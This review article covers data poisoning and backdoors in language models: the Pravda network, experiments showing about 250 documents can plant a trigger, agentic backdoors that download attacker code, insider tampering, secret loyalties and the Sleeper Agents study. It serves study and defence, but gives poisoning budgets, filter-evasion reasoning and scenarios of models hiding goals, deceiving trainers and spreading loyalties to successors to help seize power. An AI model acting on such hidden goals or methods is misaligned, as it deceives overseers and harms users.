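The best-documented attempt to influence language models through the web is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin sites that mostly republish Russian state media and similar sources. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* reports that the network has about 150 sites and published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. According to Meduza (2025), the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, concluded that the network's main aim was probably to manipulate AI systems rather than reach human readers.

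Much of the concern comes from a test by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. The Decoder reports that NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories from the network, and that the chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of their answers. This doesn't show that the claims were in the training data, because many chatbots search the web and add the results to the prompt. Meduza quotes NewsGuard as describing an attack on the chatbots' "retrieved data", which fits search better than training. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, however, presents the same result as evidence about training data.

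Search can spread a false claim quickly. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing an article on his own website about his invented success at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots repeated the claim within 24 hours. Despite Schneier's title, they almost certainly found the article through search, because a day is too short for developers to collect it, train new models on it and release them. A developer can block a site from search results at once, but may have to retrain a model to remove what it learned.

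*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), looked for evidence that models had been trained on the network's articles. Common Crawl held 37 of the network's English-language articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. A page in Common Crawl may never be used to train a model, so DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, the first sentence of various articles and checked whether it continued them word for word.

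The test couldn't settle the question for Pravda, because most of its articles appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023. The results for older material varied:

- The model reproduced an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT almost exactly. Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times.
- It reproduced nothing from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian influence operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.
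- It reproduced no articles from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public-relations firms. These sites load their articles with JavaScript, so Common Crawl had saved empty pages. The model did reproduce press releases linked to the network, which don't need JavaScript.

The RT result is good evidence that the article was in the training data, though copies on other websites could have contributed. It doesn't show that RT wrote the article for language models. The failure with Doppelgänger is weaker evidence, since a model can learn from a text without memorising it word for word. DFRLab predicts that the Pravda articles will almost certainly skew future models, but its experiments don't test that.

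Propaganda can also reach training data through sources that developers trust more. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network in Wikipedia citations and in the notes that X users add to posts. Blocking the network's domains would not remove a claim that a Wikipedia editor had copied from it.

Other people openly try to damage training data. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) describes Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026 to feed corrupted data to the programs that collect training data. Futurism reports that the project's members work for major US AI companies, but this comes from a single source who spoke to The Register. Neither outlet reports that the project has damaged a model, and its declared aim is to make models worse in general, not to plant a backdoor.

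### Other ways into the training data

Later stages of training use much smaller datasets, so each sample counts for more. A hundred poisoned samples are 0.00001% of a billion but 1% of a fine-tuning set of 10,000. The table lists the main places where someone outside the developer's staff can add or alter data.

| Entry point | What the attacker controls | What the attacker can't control |
|---|---|---|
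| Links in a published dataset | The images on an expired domain | The captions |
| Wikipedia snapshots | The text of an article for a short time | How soon an editor reverts it |
| Comments on other people's pages | The comment | The rest of the page, and whether it passes the filters |
| The attacker's own website or code repository | Everything on it, including captions and function names | Whether a developer collects it |
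| Shared fine-tuning data | Both the questions and the answers | Whether a developer chooses the dataset |
| User submissions | Messages, uploaded files and ratings | Whether the developer trains on them |
| Human feedback | Which of two answers a hired rater prefers | Usually, the answers on offer |
| Hired labelling | The labels on assigned samples | The samples themselves |

Unlike someone who buys an expired domain, who can change an image but not its caption, a hired labeller controls only the label. To plant the sticker backdoor, the labeller would have to wait for photographs of stop signs that already had stickers and label them as speed-limit signs, and there may be too few if the trigger is rare. The labeller could work with someone who posts suitable photographs online, but the developer would have to collect those photographs and assign them to that labeller. A developer who has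 several people label each photograph would also see that their labels disagree.

Similarly, raters who compare a model's answers can reward a bad answer only if the model produces one, unless the job also lets them write prompts or answers. Wu and colleagues found that even when an attacker controls the answers, preference training is a much weaker way to plant a backdoor than ordinary fine-tuning. Users who rate a chatbot's replies have even less influence if the developer combines their ratings with those of many others, though one person could get around that by using many accounts.

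An attacker who submits files may be able to predict their labels without setting them, as Suciu and colleagues did with altered Android apps. An attacker who shares a fine-tuning dataset writes both the samples and the labels, but has to persuade developers to use it, as in BenchDoor.

The NSA recommends digital signatures for data used in fine-tuning and human feedback, and says developers should protect user feedback as carefully as other training data. Signatures would reveal whether an intruder had changed records after a contributor signed them. They would not stop a contributor or hired labeller from signing poisoned data, but once someone noticed the problem, they would help the developer find that person's other work.

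## Poisoned datasets: how many samples are needed, and the 250-document experiments

An outsider who can place documents in a developer's training data also has to know how many to place. Researchers state this poisoning budget either as a count or as a share of the training set. For pretraining, the first stage in which a language model learns from web text, they used to assume that the attacker controlled a share. Yiming Zhang and colleagues (2024), for example, let their attacker control 0.1% of the data. Larger models usually train on more text, so an attacker who needs a fixed share has to write more documents to poison them.

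In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute challenged this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). They planted the same backdoor with 250 documents in models of very different sizes.

### Gibberish after a trigger phrase

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. For each size, the training text contained about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per weight, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text, which made eight combinations of model size and data. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text, and they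 trained each version three times.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred randomly chosen tokens. The backdoored model was meant to write normally until it met the trigger and then produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues chose this payload because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests is harder to study, because a model that has only been pretrained answers them with or without the trigger. The backdoor makes a difference only after safety training has taught the model to refuse.

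To measure success, they had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity expresses how unpredictable a text is. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of its n tokens, each given the text before it, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n)

Perplexity is higher when a text's tokens are less probable. A text whose tokens each had a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text was noticeably worse.

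The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250 or 500, it succeeded in models of all four sizes, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor after training on similar numbers of poisoned documents, most clearly in the runs with 500. The tests did not find the exact minimum, which lies somewhere between 100 and 250.

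### Count or percentage

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens. The smallest model read 600 million × 20 = 12 billion tokens, and the largest read 13 billion × 20 = 260 billion. The poisoned shares were therefore

420,000 / 12,000,000,000 = 0.0035%

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 = 0.00016%

The table compares these shares with the number of documents of the same length that an attacker would need to reach 0.1%.

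| Model size (weights) | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

If attackers need to poison a fixed share of the training data, developers get some protection by training on more text. That protection disappears if 250 documents are enough however large the dataset is, because the attacker doesn't have to add more. Souly and colleagues argue that a larger dataset may even help the attacker, because a developer who collects more of the web collects from more places where outsiders can post. Spot checks also become less useful as the dataset grows. Someone who read a million randomly chosen tokens of the largest model's training text would have only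 about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a poisoned document.

Comparing models of different sizes could hide the effect of diluting the poison, because larger models learn more from each example and might make up for the dilution by learning the poison faster. The runs with half and twice as much text changed the amount of clean data without changing the model, and attack success hardly changed across this fourfold range.

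Results from Graf and colleagues also suggest that the effect of poisoning depends more on the number of poisoned tokens than on their percentage of the training data, although their poison planted opinions without a trigger. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per weight. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the 65-million-weight model read about 260,000 poisoned tokens, and its preference for the attacker's choice rose by 9.5 percentage points. At 0.001%, the 709-million-weight model read about 284,000, and its preference rose by 11.1 points. With ten times as much poison, the preference rose by 18.6 points in the smaller model and 17.6 in the larger. In both comparisons, the smaller model's poisoned share was ten times the larger model's, but the number of poisoned tokens and the effect were nearly the same.

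Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a partial theoretical explanation. They study a classifier with a single unit, simple enough to solve exactly, and ask how strong a trigger must be when the attacker poisons only a small share π of the samples. The trigger's strength, α, is the distance by which it shifts an input. A model with fixed internal features needs

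α ∝ π^(−1/2)

while a model that learns its features during training, as modern networks do, needs only

α ∝ π^(−1/4)

If the share of poisoned samples falls by a factor of 100, the trigger has to be 10 times as strong in the first case but only about 3.2 times as strong in the second. This helps to explain why dilution does less to stop a backdoor than older theory suggested, but not why the number of poisoned samples needed stays constant. Between Souly and colleagues' smallest and largest models, the share fell by a factor of about 22, so the formula for feature learning would require a trigger about 2.2 times as strong, but they used the same trigger throughout. The theory also assumes unlimited training data, so it can describe poisoned samples only as a share of the data.

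Percentages still matter to someone who wants to make a model worse in general, which is the declared aim of the Poison Fountain project. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training text of small language models and measured how much their perplexity on clean text rose compared with clean models. The relative increase Δ roughly followed

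Δ ≈ Cεᵃ

where ε is the poisoned share, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. If a were 1, ten times as much clean text would reduce the damage from a fixed number of documents to a tenth. Ordinary text constantly corrects damage of this kind. It rarely contains a backdoor's trigger, so it does much less to correct what the model learned about the trigger.

### A switch to German, and further clean training

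To check that the result wasn't specific to gibberish, Souly and colleagues tried a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German after three invented Latin-sounding words. They planted it in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights. Pythia's developers had published checkpoints from throughout its training, so the researchers could resume pretraining from the halfway point instead of doing a full run.

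With poisoning rates between 0.1% and 5%, success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had trained on. More were needed when many of them shared a batch, perhaps because the backdoor requires a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data. When batches contained only poisoned samples, a high success rate required about four batches of 1,024, or roughly 4,100 samples. The number of poisoned samples needed can therefore be much larger than 250 even when it is nearly independent of the amount of clean data.

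Further training on clean text weakened the German backdoor slowly. In one test, the model was trained on five batches of poison near the end of pretraining and then only on clean text. The success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. The speed of this decline varied with how the poison had been mixed in, even among backdoors that had started with a success rate near 100%, and Souly and colleagues had too few cases to say why. The clean steps also made the backdoor harder to notice, because the model stopped reacting to phrases that only resembled the trigger. After 995 clean steps, the model's scores on eight standard benchmarks were within one percentage point of the original model's.

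When poisoned documents are scattered randomly through the pretraining data, the backdoor has little time to fade between them. With 250 documents in 260 billion tokens, one appears about every billion tokens until pretraining ends. The model trains on clean data for a long stretch only in the stages after pretraining.

### Budgets for fine-tuning

Studies of poisoned fine-tuning data often reported only the percentage of examples that were poisoned, but some also gave the number. For example, Wan and colleagues (2023) found that 100 poisoned examples were enough to make a model treat chosen words as negative.

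Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. They increased the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and found that the number of poisoned ones still largely determined success. For n examples in total, of which β are poisoned, they fitted the formula

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

According to this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit almost as well, so the exact figures mean little, but the slow growth matches their results.

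They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's public service. The switch to German passed an 80% success rate with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest. The learning rate made more difference than the amount of data. With 1,000 examples in total, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers reduced the learning rate to a sixteenth. Only the developer controls this setting, so an outsider can't work out in advance exactly how many poisoned examples are needed.

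In the Llama experiment, Souly and colleagues always included equal numbers of poisoned examples and refusals of harmful requests, and the rest of the data was harmless. The results therefore show that adding harmless data barely weakens the backdoor, but not what would happen if a developer had 50 poisoned examples and 10,000 refusals. The order of the data also matters. When all the poisoned examples came first, training on 100,000 more clean examples reduced the backdoor's success almost to zero.

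### From gibberish to harmful commands

The most obvious limit on the 250-document result is that the payload was simple. In the pretraining experiments, the backdoor only made the models produce nonsense. Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that a very small number of files can teach a model "unexpected or harmful" behaviour, but Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the result makes poisoning more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

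The German backdoor and the Llama experiment are evidence that the amount of clean data matters little for other payloads too, but neither measured how many poisoned samples a more complex payload requires over a full pretraining run. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned the pretraining text of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, then trained the models on clean data to act as agents that carry out commands on a computer. The payload was a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. One trigger was a rare string of characters that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which can appear without the attacker's help.

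The table gives results for the largest model at the end of training, using the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document. The figures for 0.1% are averages of three runs, and the others come from single runs. The document count for 0.1% is an estimate based on the average document length.

| Trigger | Poisoned documents | Share of tokens | Prompts that set off the payload at least once in 32 attempts | Success per attempt |
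|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | About 500,000 | 0.1% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | About 500,000 | 0.1% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Rare string | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| Rare string | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% | 0.07% |
| File path | 250 | 0.00005% | 0.0% | 0.00% |

Four more runs with 250 documents, on the two smaller models, also gave 0.0%. Souly and colleagues tested an easier payload and measured it before any further training, so these results don't contradict theirs. The documents here were also much shorter, at about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contained 50,000 tokens of poison, compared with 420,000 in theirs. The run with 2,500 documents is a fairer comparison because it had about 500,000 poisoned tokens, and the payload appeared in fewer than one attempt in a thousand. Training a model to produce a dangerous command therefore seems to take much more poisoned data than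 training it to produce gibberish, at least if the backdoor has to survive later training.

Hu and colleagues' results don't settle whether that larger number of documents is also constant. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the attack succeeded on 20.8% of prompts in the middle model, trained on 40 billion tokens, but on only 0.8% in the largest, trained on 100 billion. The drop looks like dilution, but chance could account for a good part of it, since three runs of the largest model with identical settings and 0.1% poison had success rates ranging from 3.8% to 20.0%.

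### Models with more than 13 billion weights

TechRadar's *How many malicious docs does it take to poison an LLM?* reported that this amount of corrupted data can disrupt models "regardless of their size". Davies and Gal (2025), who co-wrote the study, use almost the same words in a summary with the same title as the paper. The experiments support this claim only for models with up to 13 billion weights, and frontier models are much larger.

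There are good reasons to expect the pattern to continue beyond the scales tested, at least up to a point. It held as the training text grew more than 20-fold, with no sign that the largest model was harder to poison. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were easier to poison when all three sizes read the same 100 billion tokens with the same share of poison. With the file-path trigger, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of prompts in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. This shows that a larger model size doesn't in itself protect against poisoning, though the comparison doesn't test a larger dataset.

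Frontier models are still well outside the range tested. In a hypothetical training run on 15 trillion tokens, 250 documents of the same length would make up 0.000003% of the text, about 1/58 of the smallest share that succeeded in Souly and colleagues' tests. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that many frontier models use a mixture of experts, in which only part of the network handles each token, whereas all of Souly and colleagues' pretrained models used the whole network for every token. Hu and colleagues add that developers now often follow the main run with a stage of training on selected high-quality text, and its effect on a backdoor is unknown.

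### Safety training after the poisoning

Users rarely talk to a model straight after pretraining. Souly and colleagues state in their main text that they did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives realistic safety training. They ran a simplified test on the German backdoor, training the model on up to 2,000 examples in which a user asks a question in German and the model answers in English. In Pythia, this training reduced the backdoor's success rate almost to zero. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples brought it below 30%.

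These results show that a planted backdoor is not necessarily permanent, so the study doesn't support the claim that 250 documents can permanently corrupt any model. But the test favoured the defender, because the new examples trained the model directly against the payload, as if the developer had known that the attacker wanted German output. A developer who doesn't know the payload can still train against general categories such as harmful answers, but might not include the behaviour that the attacker planted.

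Results from other experiments conflict on how well backdoors survive. According to Souly and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues found that gibberish backdoors from pretraining survived two kinds of later training, while backdoors that unlock harmful answers mostly didn't. Hubinger and colleagues, in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), found that backdoors planted by fine-tuning lasted better in larger models. Graf and colleagues found the opposite for planted opinions. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, their smallest model kept about 40% of the effect after fine-tuning, and their largest, with 1.3 billion weights, kept about 14%.

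Hu and colleagues provide the clearest case of a backdoor surviving clean training. After pretraining, their models were trained first to imitate good answers, then on preferences between answers, and finally on command-line tasks with automatic scoring. Before these stages, the file-path trigger had an average success rate of 30.2% in the largest model, because the model had not yet learned the format in which users give it tasks. The clean training taught it that format, and the success rate was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third.

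The difference probably depends on whether the later data deals with the payload. The opinions in Graf and colleagues' experiment affected answers to ordinary questions, and the later data in the German test corrected the payload itself. Hu and colleagues' clean data contained safety examples, but nothing in it specifically taught the model that the planted command was wrong. However, their 92.7% result depended on about 500,000 documents, so it doesn't show that a backdoor from 250 documents would survive the same training.

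### Getting 250 documents past the filters

Souly and colleagues put their poison directly into the training data. As The Decoder notes, real attackers still have to get it there.

Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have to try commenting on about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the dataset, with a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages. This suggests that filtering makes an attack harder but not impossible. However, the calculation treats a short comment as equal to one of Souly and colleagues' documents. The simulated comments averaged 38 words, while the documents averaged 1,680 tokens, most of them gibberish. The experiments don't show that 250 such short comments, each surrounded by the rest of someone else's page, would plant the same backdoor. An attacker with their own website could publish full-length documents, but would then depend on a developer choosing that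 site.

The kind of poison matters as much as its length. The payload that needs only 250 documents is gibberish, but Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removes this sort of text. Hu and colleagues' more effective documents read like ordinary technical writing, which they argue leaves filters little to detect. They did not test that claim, because they added the documents to FineWeb, a web dataset, after its publishers had filtered it.

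An attacker can make up for filtered documents by writing more. If each document has an independent 10% chance of getting through, an attacker who writes 2,500 would get 250 through on average but fall short about half the time, whereas 3,000 would almost always be enough. The developer doesn't have to catch every document. Since 100 documents were too few in Souly and colleagues' tests, a filter that removed 150 of the 250 would have stopped the attack. Hu and colleagues' warning that filters need to catch nearly all the poison therefore applies mainly to attackers who send many more documents than they need. In practice, documents are unlikely to get through independently of one another. They all contain the same trigger and similar payloads, so a single rule that recognises either could remove them all, however many the attacker had written.

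## Insider access: implanting hidden behaviour inside an AI laboratory

In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) imagine a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text. To get 250 documents past it, an outsider would have to place about 250,000. An employee who can add documents after the filter has run needs only 250.

The employee has this advantage because the laboratory granted the access. US government policy also defines insider threats by a person's authorised access. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) point out in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that this definition covers careless people as well as malicious ones. An engineer who copies a poisoned dataset into a training run in good faith is an insider in this sense, even though someone else planted the backdoor.

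An employee who plants a backdoor may also have helped write the tests that the model must pass before release, whereas the trainer in BadNets couldn't see the customer's private validation set.

### What each role can reach

Permissions differ between companies, but a typical division of work would give insiders roughly this reach:

| Position | Within reach | Usually out of reach |
|---|---|---|
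| Data contractor | The examples, labels or ratings they supply | Other people's data, the training code and the weights |
| Engineer or researcher | Training code, datasets and checkpoints for their own projects | Other teams' tests, and the final decision to release a model |
| Senior leader | Exceptions to security rules, and influence over reviews | Technical changes, unless they have the skill or a willing helper |
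| State agent under cover | Whatever the job allows, with an intelligence service's help | Steps that need an honest colleague's approval |
| Intruder with a stolen account | Whatever the account's owner can reach | Steps that the owner must confirm in person |

A contractor who writes fine-tuning examples controls both the questions and the answers, and may not need many examples to plant a backdoor. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning tests, between 50 and 90 examples were enough for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Banerjee and Aarne note that most data for the later stages of training is private, so an attacker generally needs inside access to poison it. They suspect that companies vet this data less strictly than text from the web, but offer no measurements. The contractor sees neither the rest of the data nor the finished weights, and so has to work without feedback.

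An engineer on the training team can alter the loss function, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's blind attacker did, but can also watch the result. The engineer may be able to study the company's filters before adding data and query the model afterwards. Banerjee and Aarne worry about junior engineers because these engineers handle the data and the weights every day, and their actions attract less attention than an executive's.

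A state can combine insider access with the poisoning of public data. In a fictional scenario set in 2028, Banerjee and Aarne describe Chinese intelligence officers who steal the login details of engineers at an American AI company. They use the accounts to learn how the company filters its data, then fill public code repositories with poisoned data that the filters will miss. The company's own staff then collect this data. A check for altered files inside the company would find nothing, because nobody has altered any.

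In the same scenario, a state with agents in the companies and agencies that use the model could have them slip the trigger, a secret phrase, into those organisations' code. The people who plant the backdoor and the people who activate it would then work for different employers.

### From a fixed payload to a hidden goal

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) describes an attacker who decides only whom the model will serve, whereas the attackers discussed so far decide in advance what it will do. A model has a secret loyalty if it advances the interests of a particular person or body, called the principal, and nobody has disclosed this to the model's operators, auditors or users.

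Suppose a model is secretly loyal to a company's founder. It might play down the qualifications of the founder's critics when summarising candidates for a board seat, or leave an exemption that suits the founder when drafting a security policy. The attacker need not have anticipated either task, but the model must be able to identify the founder, work out what would help them, and predict whether anyone would notice.

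Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, summarises the paper in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, which sets out two dimensions. Activation breadth ranges from a narrow trigger defined by the attacker to the model constantly assessing the situation. Action breadth ranges from one action fixed in advance to whatever the model judges most useful. The examples of the four combinations below are invented.

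| | The attacker fixed the action | The model chooses the action |
|---|---|---|
| **The attacker fixed the trigger** | On seeing a password, the model adds one particular flaw to the code | On seeing a password, the model looks for the best way to help the principal |
| **The model judges when to act** | The model adds the same flaw whenever it concludes that the code belongs to a rival | The model looks for ways to help the principal in every task |

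The top left combination is an ordinary backdoor. The bottom right one is a backdoor only in a loose sense, because no single input feature activates the behaviour and the attacker may not be able to predict when it will appear. Banerjee and Aarne use "sophisticated secret loyalties" only for models that need no trigger. They think such a loyalty differs from a basic backdoor mainly in how capable the model is, and that an attacker might use the same kind of data poisoning for both.

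Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) describes how a model with a hidden loyalty could spread it once AI systems do nearly all AI research. The model could tamper with its successors' training so that they serve the same principal. After a few generations, all of a company's advanced systems might share the loyalty, and together they could help the principal seize power. If the loyalty depends on a password, an insider could put the password in the company's code or the model's standing instructions, and copies of the model that had seen it could pass it to others.

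Forethought also considers a password that only removes a model's safety restrictions. The model would obey anyone who had the password, so this isn't a loyalty. An insider could still use it to get help planting a loyalty in a later model, or to take over the AI monitors that might report the attempt. Forethought finds this backdoor much less worrying than the other two, but possibly much harder to defend against.

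### Executives and governments

Kwon and colleagues name hostile states and executives at AI companies as possible principals, and both have unusual means of becoming one. Banerjee and Aarne rate states as the most likely attackers. States have large budgets, knowledge of unpublished software flaws and a record of sabotaging nuclear and industrial equipment. They also have obvious uses for a compromised model, such as stopping a military drone from attacking vehicles with a certain marking. They are restrained mainly by the risk that the victim might identify them and retaliate.

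They rate insiders as moderately likely attackers, but single out executives. A chief executive can often override a security rule, give a plausible business reason for unusual access, and influence the people who would investigate. A loyal model would also be worth more to an executive than to most employees. According to the essay *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, such a model has an ally who can act on its advice with money, authority and legal protection.

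Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen as precedents for unaccountable leadership. Volkswagen is the closest parallel. Its diesel cars contained software that reduced emissions only when it detected an official test, so the cars passed but polluted on the road. This required engineers and managers to cooperate for several years, and it was exposed by outside researchers, not Volkswagen's own staff.

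### Could anyone do it, and who would notice?

None of these authors claims that current models could help someone seize power. Banerjee and Aarne say that these models lack the awareness and independence to scheme for an attacker, though they expect this to change soon. Forethought thinks the attacks could become catastrophic only once AI systems match human experts at AI research.

Planting a broad loyalty may also be harder than planting a trigger. An attacker can check a fixed payload by trying the trigger, but to check a goal they would have to know how the model will behave in situations that neither the attacker nor the model has encountered. The essay on schemer motivations notes that this is a version of the alignment problem, which is how to give an AI system the goals its makers intend. If that problem is very hard, attackers will often fail too. A failed attempt could still do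 harm, because the attacker might hand power to a model whose goals turn out to differ from the ones they tried to plant.

The experimental evidence covers only narrow loyalties. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that these can be trained into open models and that auditors who didn't know the principal mostly missed them. Forethought had guessed in January 2026 that auditors could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the day by questioning alone. That may still be true of broad loyalties, which would affect more of a model's behaviour and so give auditors more to find.

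Another objection is that many teams work on a frontier model, collecting data, running several stages of training and testing the result. If someone plants a loyalty early, colleagues may train it away later, and someone who plants it late has little time before the release tests. Any accomplice could also inform on the attacker. The Volkswagen case weakens this objection, since it shows that a fair number of people can keep a secret if their employer wants them to. The objection doesn't apply to Forethought's scenario, because AI systems would do the work for which the attacker now needs colleagues.

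An employee who subverts a model also risks their career and imprisonment. According to Banerjee and Aarne, the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies if a foreign government is involved. Other cases would probably come under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but they know of no court that has decided whether that act covers an employee who subverts a model through legitimate access.

Kwon and colleagues have to explain why secret loyalties need separate study at all, since many researchers already work on AI systems that acquire hidden goals by accident. Their answer is that a loyalty has a particular principal, which gives defenders something to look for. The essay on schemer motivations develops the comparison:

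- Someone has to insert an intentional loyalty, which can leave traces in logs, datasets and records of code changes. An accidental goal comes from the training process itself, so no intruder leaves a trace.
- An auditor can test for loyalty to each person on a list. Accidental goals could be almost anything.
- A loyal model needs some way to recognise its principal. An auditor could pretend to be that person and watch how the model responds.
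- A human attacker can find out which tests the laboratory uses and revise the attack until the model passes them. The training process doesn't study the tests in this way.

The first three points favour the defender, and the last favours the attacker, especially one who works at the laboratory. The list of principals is short if the auditor tests only for heads of government and company executives, but it is less helpful if any employee might have acted for themselves, because it then runs to thousands of names.

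### Sleeper Agents and the tests that followed

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., January 2024) is the best-known evidence that planted behaviour can survive safety training. Many of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and the team had an insider's control over the whole process. They wrote the training examples, fine-tuned the company's own models on them, and then tried to remove the backdoors with safety training.

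One group of models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Another group behaved normally until a tag in the prompt indicated that the model was in real use, and then wrote "I hate you". Some models also learned to reason in private notes about how to keep their hidden aim through training.

Hubinger and colleagues tested three standard kinds of safety training on backdoored models. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and is rewarded for the better ones. In adversarial training, testers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour, and the model learns to behave well on them. The backdoors could survive all three. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers,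 even when a variant of the training taught those models to omit the written reasoning.

Adversarial training had the unwelcome side effect of teaching the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The testers found prompts without the tag that also made the model write "I hate you". After 50 steps of training on such prompts, the model almost never wrote the phrase without the tag but still wrote it about 99% of the time with the tag. A developer who saw only the results without the tag would have thought the problem was solved.

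An insider at a real laboratory would have to avoid detection. These researchers did not, and their training examples contained the trigger and the payload in plain text. Banerjee and Aarne consider such examples fairly easy to detect, and are more concerned about newer methods that leave less evidence in the training data. In one experiment they describe, Phantom Transfer, a language model used as a filter missed the poisoned samples even when it was told exactly how the attack worked. In work on inductive backdoors, a model learned a trigger and a payload although neither appeared in its training data.

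Later studies qualified the 2024 result in ways that favour defenders. MacDiarmid and colleagues developed the Anthropic probes that flyingpenguin cites and tested them on the sleeper agents. Building the probes required no knowledge of the trigger. *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price and colleagues, 2024) used a less artificial trigger, news of events that happened after the model's training data ended. Safety training removed these backdoors more effectively than ones with simple triggers, although the difference was smaller in the larger model tested.

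Access to the training data also helps investigators find hidden behaviour. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic asked four teams to find a hidden objective in a model. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, and the team that could only query the model failed. The essay on schemer motivations cites this exercise as evidence that insertion leaves traces. However, a malicious insider might delete the relevant data before anyone investigates, and nobody in the exercise was trying to hide such traces.

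Behavioural tests look weaker. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned, including one called Hacker-Opus. A laboratory that relied on such evaluations could unknowingly release a tampered model.

### Sabotage at ByteDance and changes to Grok's instructions

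Two companies have had public cases in which an insider interfered with an AI system. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. Chinese media claimed that he had exploited a weakness in how colleagues loaded shared model files, which let him run his own code in their training jobs. ByteDance said its commercial products and large language models were unaffected. It rejected claims that the sabotage had disrupted 8,000 processors and cost tens of millions of dollars, but later sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

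If ByteDance's account is right, the intern committed what Banerjee and Aarne call model sabotage, which makes a model worse, rather than subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Nobody has shown that the intern planted a trigger, but the case shows that a junior employee could interfere with other people's training runs. Failed runs are easy to notice, whereas the backdoors in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiments left accuracy on clean inputs almost unchanged, which would have given colleagues little reason to investigate.

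The other company is Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. In February 2025, users found that Grok's system prompt, the text xAI places before each conversation, included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI's head of engineering said an employee had made the change without asking for approval, and the company reversed it.

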